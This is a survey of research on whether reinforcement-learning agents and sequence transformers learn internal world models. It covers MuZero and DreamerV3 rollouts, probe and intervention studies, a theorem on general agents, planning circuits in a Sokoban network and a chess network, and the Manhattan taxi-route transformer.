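Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) trained MuZero on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures. The decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength, but it pushed the latent states to retain information about how the game looks, which the original MuZero's training did not encourage.

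The decoded pictures confirm that the model becomes less accurate as it predicts further ahead. Go and Gomoku boards were still clear after a few imagined steps but blurred by 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or vanished sooner. The decoder failed to show the ball in Breakout even from the current screen, although the agent averaged 359 points. The latent state may still have contained information about the ball, since the ball covers so few pixels that a decoder loses little accuracy by leaving it out.

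Guei and colleagues also suggest that MuZero plays well despite such errors because its search uses values averaged over many imagined states. For example, if the true value is 0.5, estimates of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 are all wrong but average to 0.5. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 successive states reduced the error considerably, because the model overestimated some values and underestimated others. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range however long the rollout.

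In Gomoku, the search even examined impossible boards, where play continued after one side had won or a stone was placed on an occupied point. The decoded pictures of these boards were blurred, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the end of the game. An impossible board doesn't harm the choice of move if its predicted value still shows who has won.

This tolerance has limits. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations. Averaging also cancels errors only when some estimates are too high and others too low. If every estimate is 0.2 too high, so is the average, as happens when a simulator consistently gives too much reward for hiding.

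### Latent rollout consistency

Value equivalence asks little of a model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a much stricter standard. Let f be the environment's true transition, f̂ the model's learned one, and r(s) the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s. A world model is faithful if

1. f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a, and
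2. r gives different latent states to different environment states.

The first condition means that predicting the next latent state gives the same result as letting the environment take a step and encoding the result. The second requires the model to keep all information about the state. A model that merges the kitchen and the bedroom breaks the second condition even if it is perfect for its task, so an unfaithful model can still be good for planning.

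To test the first condition, they introduce latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The model starts from the beginning of a recorded episode, receives the recorded actions but no further observations, and predicts a latent state ẑ for step H. The encoder produces another latent state, z, from the real observations up to that step. If z̄ is the average of z over all episodes, then

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

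where both sums run over all episodes and all the numbers in the latent state. A perfect model scores 100%, and one that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0%. A collapsed encoder can also produce latent states that are easy to predict, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use probes as well, to check whether the latent state contains the physical quantities.

The study tested three kinds of model. DreamerV3 learns by rebuilding images and predicting rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and values without rebuilding images, much as MuZero does. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, and a separate planner uses the trained model afterwards. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, swing up a pole on a cart (CartPole), and touch a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Each model learned either from the exact physical state or from images.

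DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks from images even though their LRC was very low. On CartPole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained versions on images with the true velocities added. Some of these earned high reward without good rollouts, and others produced good rollouts without earning high reward.

| Model and input | LRC at 10 steps | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
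| TD-MPC2, exact state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, exact state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

At 30 steps, the second version of TD-MPC2 predicted little better than if it had always guessed the average latent state, but it earned almost as much reward as the first version. LeWM's rollouts remained accurate, but its reward collapsed. LeWM has no trained policy or value estimate to help its planner, and swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps over which its predictions were good.

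DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 succeed partly because they receive a new observation at every step. It also helps that DreamerV3 uses rollouts only in training. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for errors in the predicted dynamics.

The probes showed that one source of the bad rollouts was poorly encoded velocity. Their error for positions and angles was mostly between 0% and 7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled data. For velocities it was 3% to 22%, and models trained on images did much worse than those trained on exact states. A single image shows the pole's position but not its speed. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities along with one image raised its LRC at 10 steps from 27.7% to 79.5%, but the same change did not help DreamerV3.

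Missing velocities explain only part of LeWM's failures. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the exact CartPole state through a fixed, reversible scrambling before giving it to LeWM. The input still contained all the information, including the velocities, but LeWM solved the task only when the scrambling had at most one layer.

The three tasks are simple and deterministic, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples, not as evidence about all latent models. The test episodes also used random actions. He et al. found that MuZero's errors grow as actions depart from those the agent usually takes, so DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may predict better when they choose the actions themselves. LeWM had an advantage in this test because half its training episodes came from the same random process. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider claim in their abstract that none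 of the models solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. This claim fits the models trained on images better than it fits the LeWM trained on exact states, which solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9%.

### Reading game variables and changing them

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for two models that predict images. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

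In Breakout, linear probes on IRIS and DIAMOND recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly. They were less accurate for the ball, with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND for its horizontal position, and only 0.58 and 0.57 for its height. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the R² values for the ball were at least 0.95.

A probe on the raw pixels of Breakout also recovered the paddle and the score almost perfectly, so by the criterion of Li and colleagues those two results are not evidence that the models learned anything. The same probe failed completely on the ball, so the ball results are better evidence of learning. But the part of IRIS that encodes single images already reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02.

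Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses this information in Breakout by pushing its activations along the direction that a probe reads. Larger pushes changed the predicted symbols more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Pushing along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of pushing along a ball direction. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations, but reports no comparison with random directions, and a large enough push in any direction might disturb the predictions. The test also measured only how much the predictions changed, so it doesn't show whether the ball then appeared in the right place.

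Liu and Chen (2026) ran a harder test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a small recurrent network on two colliding discs, then edited its latent state once to represent a change in one disc's velocity. The network then had to run on its own for 12 steps and follow the path the disc would really have taken. Editing 4 of the state's 192 dimensions was enough, and the method also worked on newly trained networks. This is better evidence that the dynamics use the edited information. However, the network's training had included examples of such velocity changes, and edits to position failed the control tests.

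Zhang's findings are compatible with poor rollouts. The probes use single frames, which show position better than velocity, and a model that represents the ball's current position correctly can still predict its movement incorrectly.

### The same information arranged differently

Wang, Zuo and colleagues found that the same information can produce very different behaviour (*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, 2026). They studied LeWM with a planner that encodes a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to the encoded goal. The planner therefore depends on distances between latent states.

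Suppose a robot has to push a block to a target, and only the block's position matters. Plan A leaves the block 1 cm from the target and the arm 5 cm from its position in the goal picture. Plan B leaves the block 4 cm from the target and the arm exactly where the picture shows it. If the latent state lists both positions in centimetres, plan A ends √(1² + 5²) = 5.1 units from the goal and plan B ends 4 units away, so a planner that minimizes this distance picks the worse plan. If the latent state lists the block's position in millimetres and the arm's in centimetres, the distances are 11.2 and 40, and the planner picks plan A. A probe can recover both positions perfectly from either latent state.

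On PushT, a block-pushing task, Wang and colleagues compared four versions of LeWM trained with different additional objectives. The probes' R² for state and actions differed by at most 0.03 between versions, but success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The most successful version had also learned to infer which action connects two successive latent states, and which action a demonstrator took on the way to a goal. The weakest version's success rate had a standard deviation of 12 points across evaluation runs, much smaller than the 43-point gap between the weakest and most successful versions.

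To measure the difference that the probes missed, they ranked 64 random plans by latent distance from the goal, then by how close each came to the goal in the simulator. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for the plain version and about 0.41 for the best. The higher correlation explains only part of the improvement. A version trained on the first additional objective alone had a correlation of 0.42 but succeeded only 64% of the time. A model that ranks random plans well may still misrank the few nearly optimal plans from which the planner makes its final choice.

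### Predicting what an action changes

A planner has to predict how much difference each action makes, which is harder than predicting the outcome. Suppose a running robot will be moving at 3.2 metres per second after action A and 3.0 after action B. If a model predicts 3.0 for A and 3.2 for B, each prediction is off by less than 7%, but a planner choosing for speed will pick the slower action.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, isolates this difference with a three-stage test. The first stage checks whether a probe can read the quantity of interest from the latent state. The second checks whether the probe can detect the real effect of an action in latent states encoded after it. If both succeed, the third stage compares the model's imagined effect with the real one.

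Vakalis applied the test to three LeWM models of a simulated running cheetah, using the speed of its body five steps ahead. The probes recovered the current speed with an R² of about 0.6. For the imagined effects of actions, R² was between −6.33 and −3.36, which is worse than predicting no effect. The models moved the latent state as a whole in roughly the right direction, but the part of the change that represented speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. However, the probes were a weak measure of these effects, since their R² was only 0.13 to 0.20 even for the real ones.

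The extreme failure did not occur in every model and task. Five models of another type, PreJEPA, predicted almost no effect for the cheetah instead of a wrong one. The probes detected real effects much better on a task of spinning an object with a finger, and only one of three LeWM models did worse there than predicting no effect. For all of these models, the probe was still less accurate on the predicted outcome than on the real one.

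Vakalis also compared five published TD-MPC2 models of different sizes on the cheetah task, this time by how well they predicted quantities such as speed. Models with larger errors in these predictions tended to earn less total reward (rank correlation −0.90), although all five predicted rewards with low error. The largest model was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting the other quantities, and its performance collapsed. Five related models on one task are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a model can predict rewards accurately and still lead an agent to act poorly.

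For DreamerV3, Vakalis tested only whether probes could read the current state. They could read it from the probabilities that the encoder assigns to possible codes, but not reliably from the network's memory or from the code that the program samples from those probabilities. A researcher who had probed only the sampled code might have concluded that the information was missing.

### What reward, probes and rollouts can reveal

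Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider separated the three measures experimentally. They had a planner control CartPole using the true simulator instead of a learned model, then damaged one part of the system at a time.

| Damage | Probe accuracy | LRC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the transitions | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noise in the encoder | High | Collapses | Can stay high |

When they also scrambled the state reversibly, a linear probe did badly before they had added any noise, although a nonlinear probe recovered everything.

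High reward therefore shows that the whole agent works in the situations where its developers tested it, but not that the model is accurate or how the agent will act when the usual action stops working. Probes show that the latent state contains a quantity, but not whether the model will predict correctly how that quantity changes or whether the planner gives it the right weight. A rollout test can expose wrong dynamics, but its result depends on the actions used, and a low score may come from details that the agent never needs. Comparing the effects of different actions from the same state comes closest to what a planner does, but it requires an environment that researchers can reset.

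None of these measures explains a particular decision. MuZero chooses a move in Go by averaging the results of 800 simulations, which run through latent states that need not correspond to real boards. Guei and colleagues could turn some of those states into pictures only because they had trained a decoder alongside the model. Even with a picture of an imagined board, a person would still have to work out why the program gave it a high value.

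## Agents with no built-in model: Sokoban and chess networks

Unlike MuZero and DreamerV3, a model-free agent has no separate network for predicting the next state, so researchers don't know in advance whether it has learned a world model or where to look for one. They can either prove that an agent with certain abilities must have learned one, or search for one inside a trained network.

### A proof about general agents

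In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, one can work out its environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the transition probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees the true state.

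The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called subgoals, in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

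Since the environment can be random, even a perfect agent will sometimes fail. Richens and colleagues therefore compare the agent with the best possible one. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n,

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent reaches it).

If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.5 must succeed at least 30% of the time. The theorem says that for n greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

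|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

To obtain the estimate, a questioner gives the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot both reach, and watches which one it pursues. Suppose the door in the robot's corridor now sticks. Each push from cell 5 takes the robot through to cell 6 with a probability of 0.7, which the questioner doesn't know, and the robot can always walk back. The questioner tells the robot to do either of the following:

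- step left, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times
- stand still for one step, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times

The robot's first action shows which option it has chosen. The questioner repeats the question for different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Stand still |
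| 6 | 35% | 65% | Stand still |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Step left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Step left |

A perfect robot switches to stepping left when k reaches 7, so the questioner estimates the probability at 7/10. The estimate is exactly right only because the true value is a multiple of 0.1. This goal has a depth of 21, with one subgoal for the first action and two for each push, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 at that depth. A robot with a δ of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

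Deeper goals give better estimates. To guarantee an error below 0.05 for this door, the questioner needs a perfect robot that can handle goals with 84 pushes, or a robot with a δ of 0.9 that can handle goals with 840. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have accurate knowledge of its environment, provided that its failure rate doesn't rise on very long goals.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If each push also has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the error allowed after 84 pushes is 0.011, more than the probability of 0.01 itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one limited to goals of a certain depth, need not have learned about some unlikely transitions.

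They also proved that an agent reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if it is only good at goals that its first action must achieve immediately. Such an agent can identify the action most likely to work without estimating its probability of success.

In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Nobody knows how well the method would work in a much larger environment.

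### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below 0.5. An agent with a δ of 0.5 could toss a coin between the two options whatever the value of k, so its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is weaker for agents that randomise. With 84 pushes and a δ of 0.4, it allows an error of about 0.12, compared with 0.065 for an agent that doesn't.

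The result also holds when the agent cannot see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals have no time limit. A robot wandering at random in complete darkness will eventually have pushed the door ten times. Its only real decision is the first action, and to choose it correctly the robot must know how often the door opens.

Cifuentes points out that the goals still refer to true states, so the robot could reach a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and everything looked the same to it, the robot would not need to know anything about the door. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

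Cifuentes found simpler questions that also work. Suppose a perfect robot would rather aim to get through the door three times in a row than aim to fail on a single try, but would rather aim to fail on a single try than aim to get through four times in a row. If p is the probability of getting through on each try, the first choice means that p³ is at least 1 − p, and the second means that p⁴ is at most 1 − p. Together they put p between 0.682 and 0.725.

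### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues say that it does not show how the agent uses this information, or whether it plans with it. The theorem would apply even to an agent that looked up the right action for every goal and history in a table.

The theorem also doesn't show where in the agent the information is. The method uses only the agent's actions, which is useful when a company keeps its network's weights private, but it can't determine whether the network has a separate part for predictions or spreads them across all its weights.

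The recovered model is in human terms only because the questioner supplied them. The questions about the door work because the questioner can name the state "in cell 6" and the robot can pursue it, but nobody can ask about a quantity that people have no word for.

The theorem also requires an agent that accepts many different goals. A program trained to play one game for one kind of reward doesn't meet this requirement, so researchers have to examine its internals to find out whether it has a world model.

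### Reading future moves in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. In the usual training set-up, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, and gains 10 points for finishing the level.

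In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such tasks called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that later researchers studied has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers that line up with the squares of the board. The network learns only from reward, but it rivals model-based agents such as MuZero at Sokoban. It also solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before its first move, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

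Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for the agent's plan. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. They needed only the network's 32 numbers for that square, and adding those for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores its plan for each square at the matching place in its grid.

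When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first extended an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These observations come from individual examples, so they don't show how often the network revises its plans like this.

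To test whether the plan controls the agent, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to mark the squares on the short route as never used and the start of the long route as the next move. The change counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. When the routes were for the agent, this worked in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. When the routes were for a box, it worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

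In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on a DRC playing difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted box moves with more than 90% accuracy up to about 50 steps ahead. When they changed the activations to make the agent push a box in a different direction, it did so 49% of the time. Many of the failures came when the new direction would have trapped the box. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

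By contrast, changing the activations read by their probe for the agent's own steps redirected the agent only 7% of the time, although the probe predicted those steps fairly well. This is partly because the route matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Later work on the same network showed that the probe was also a poor guide to which activations to change.

### Pacing to gain time

The DRC sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. Each step lowers its score, so an observer would probably take this for confusion. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that most of these loops give the network time to finish its plan.

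Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most harm. The plan is also worse than usual when a loop starts. Its F1 score falls with both missed and false predictions, and a perfect plan scores 100%. The score was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent was not looping. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 otherwise.

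They also made the network wait for six steps at the start, which removed about three quarters of the early loops. When they replaced each loop with a wait of the same length, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Finally, they trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the networks stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same.

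The extra time helps most on levels where the obvious first push is a mistake. On levels that the network solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Some loops are probably accidents, since plans improved no faster during them than at other times.

### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this by examining the DRC's 96 channels and the weights between them. They found that 59 channels hold planned paths. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different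 directions.

They tested these labels by erasing the information the channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 58%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by about 11%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered the rate by 41%.

Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row, with nothing between them. The network first activates the "box right" channel at the squares near the box and near the target. One set of weights then copies this activation one square to the right, which extends the route from the box, and another set copies it one square to the left, which extends the route back from the target. The two halves meet after a few repetitions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights plan extension kernels. Other kernels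 pass the activation to a channel for a different direction, so a route can turn a corner. These kernels are weaker, so routes turn mainly when they can't go straight.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels. The same kernels carry these numbers back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. If a box still has two possible routes, the channels for the two directions suppress each other until only the stronger is left.

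The kernels contain part of a transition model. The weights that copy activation one square to the right represent the rule that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, and the negative numbers at walls represent the rule that boxes can't enter them. Nobody trained the network to predict either fact. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from different starting points. They then used their account to help the network solve larger levels. Strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 made longer routes stable, and the network, trained only on small boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level.

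This is an unusually detailed explanation of a trained network, but the DRC playing Sokoban is easier to explain than most networks because its grids line up with the board and people already have words for the moves it plans. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels.

Researchers have described this process in different ways. Bush and colleagues call it planning, because the network forms plans, appears to revise bad ones, and acts on the result. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more strictly, as comparing several plans by their predicted value, and found no sign of such values. *Path Channels* then showed two complete routes competing inside the network, but they compete on strength of activation, which doesn't measure the reward each route would bring. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route tends to connect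 the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Someone who had only watched the agent play would have concluded that it chooses routes by counting steps.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess has more complicated rules than Sokoban, and it involves an opponent. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search that uses the real rules of chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the network alone. The network takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass, without trying out any moves. Playing this way, it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

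The network could play well by recognising patterns in the current position, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. To find cases where this would not be enough, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed those that a weaker version of the network could solve, then those that Leela's network got wrong, which left 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

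The network is a transformer with 15 layers, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues tested what these activations do with activation patching, a type of causal intervention. They changed a position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different, and ran the network on the changed position. They then ran it on the original position, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If this sharply lowered the probability the network gave to the original best move, the replaced activations had held information the network needed to choose it.

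As expected, the most important square in the early layers was the one the researchers had changed, and in the last layers it was the square where the first move lands. In the middle layers, however, the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) became important. Replacing the activations there in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. For the most important of the other 61 squares, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

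Information about the third move has to reach the first move's landing square to affect the decision. In a transformer, parts called attention heads carry information between positions, which here are squares. One head in layer 12 often carries it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. A single number controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. When Jenner and colleagues set it to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a drop in the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing all the head's other connections at once had a much smaller effect.

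Other heads connect squares according to the way a piece moves. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. They suggest that the network uses these heads partly to work out what a piece could do after a future move. If so, the heads do a similar job to the Sokoban network's plan extension kernels. A probe on some of the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network finds a single best line.

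Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Their puzzles are unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, mostly because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Follow-up work in 2025 extended the evidence of look-ahead to seven moves.

### When the agent does not follow the plan

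*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a chess network that computes the winning line but doesn't play it, because learned preferences override it.

For example, suppose a chess network scores each move by adding two numbers, one from looking ahead and one from a general preference for keeping its pieces. Looking ahead adds 3 points to a queen sacrifice that wins the game. The preference subtracts 4, because giving up the queen was nearly always a mistake in training. The sacrifice therefore scores −1 and a quiet move scores 0, so the network would play the quiet move even though a probe would find the winning sacrifice in its activations.

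The 92% figure for Leela doesn't measure how often the network represents the winning line but still fails to solve the puzzle, because Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles it solved. To measure that, researchers would also have to probe the network on puzzles it gets wrong and count how often the probe finds the winning line.

The Sokoban network's plan can also mislead a reader because it is unfinished or because the network later replaces it. The plan is often unfinished when the agent starts to pace. The arrows for the boxes then show where the agent might push them, but not that it is about to walk in a circle. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

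To predict the agent's behaviour, an engineer therefore also needs to know whether the plan is final and what else affects the choice of action. The activations closest to the output are the most reliable guide to what the agent will do. The Sokoban network has a few channels that represent only its next action, and by changing them, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take a different action 99.7% of the time. But these channels show only one step ahead, while the box plan, which the network can still revise, extends about 50 steps ahead.

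## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes

The claim that a network can build an internal map just by learning to continue sequences goes back to Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being shown the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from the network's activations, and that editing those activations to represent a different board could change the moves it predicted. Linear probes did badly when they labeled each disc as black or white, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they work when they label each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) then found representations of the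 board in seven language models.

### Legal turns and impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on the streets of Manhattan, where anyone can compare a network's answers with the real map. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They wrote each route as a sequence of the origin, the destination, a compass direction for each move, and an end-of-ride marker. They trained three transformers only to predict the next item in such sequences. One trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and the third on 91 million random walks.

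All three networks passed the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. A linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection from that network's activations in 91% of cases, compared with 99% for the random-walk network and 10% for an untrained network.

However, a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random stores no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

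The researchers therefore set a stricter standard. A network has recovered the map if, after any legal route, it accepts exactly the continuations that the streets allow. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each of its moves a probability above 1%. Their compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Their distinction test uses two routes that end in different situations, and checks whether the network accepts continuations that are legal after only one of them in that case and rejects them in the other. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's moves with the legal move it rated least likely.

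| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 75% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 51% |

A perfect network would score 1.00 on both tests and complete every ride. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of its moves cut the share of valid rides from 99% to 66%.

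Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each network's rides. They sampled 6,400 rides and used an algorithm that kept every intersection in its real place and added a false street only when it could not fit a ride to the true ones. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. To check whether a few random errors could produce such a map, the researchers randomly changed moves in correct rides, as often as the network made mistakes. The map reconstructed from those rides looked much more like Manhattan.

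They therefore inferred that the network's internal map was incoherent. If it had a correct map and made occasional random errors, its rides should have produced something like the second map, and it should have accepted the same continuations after any two routes to the same place. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

Another possible explanation is that the transformer has an accurate map but tracks its position incorrectly. A driver with a perfect street atlas would also try to turn into a street that isn't there if she thought she was one block further north than she was. Someone who saw only her turns could not tell whether the atlas was wrong or she had mistaken her location.

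### Finding the map inside the network

MuZero and DreamerV3 can make good decisions with inaccurate models. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that the taxi network, by contrast, has an accurate map but sometimes fails to use it correctly. They studied the large network trained on random walks, which has 48 layers and represents each step of a ride as 1,600 numbers.

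To find how the network represents an intersection, the researchers averaged its activations over rides that were at that intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. The result is a direction in activation space. They could then identify the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections, when tested on rides that weren't used to compute the averages.

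To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers used an intervention they call teleportation. Suppose a taxi is at intersection X, one move west of its destination, so it should go east. From intersection T, one move south of the same destination, it should go north. The researchers subtracted the direction for X from the activations at layer 11 and added the direction for T. In 93% of 200 such cases, the network then chose the move that was right for T. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they added the direction for a random intersection instead. In a larger test, teleportation worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

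Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network represents which intersections the streets connect. They gave it a short sequence with the details of any particular ride averaged out, added the direction for one intersection to its activations, fed in a legal move, and measured which intersection's direction then grew most. For 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested, it was the intersection at the other end of the street, and for 93.3% that intersection was among the top five. In a second test, they trained probes to use the network's activations during ordinary rides to predict where each move would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections excluded from their training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

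The network tracks its position by updating a running estimate. On rides of about 30 moves, the researchers could read the current intersection from the network with 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 14.8% when they removed the position information stored at earlier steps, but was 91.7% when they kept that information for only the last six steps.

To choose among the legal turns, the network uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions in its activations that together represent the bearing from the taxi to its destination. The researchers could read this bearing with a median error of 18°. When they set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, also with a median error of 18°. When they removed the compass on trips of 18 to 32 moves, the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%, but more than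 99% of moves were still legal. Removing a random pair of directions had no such effect.

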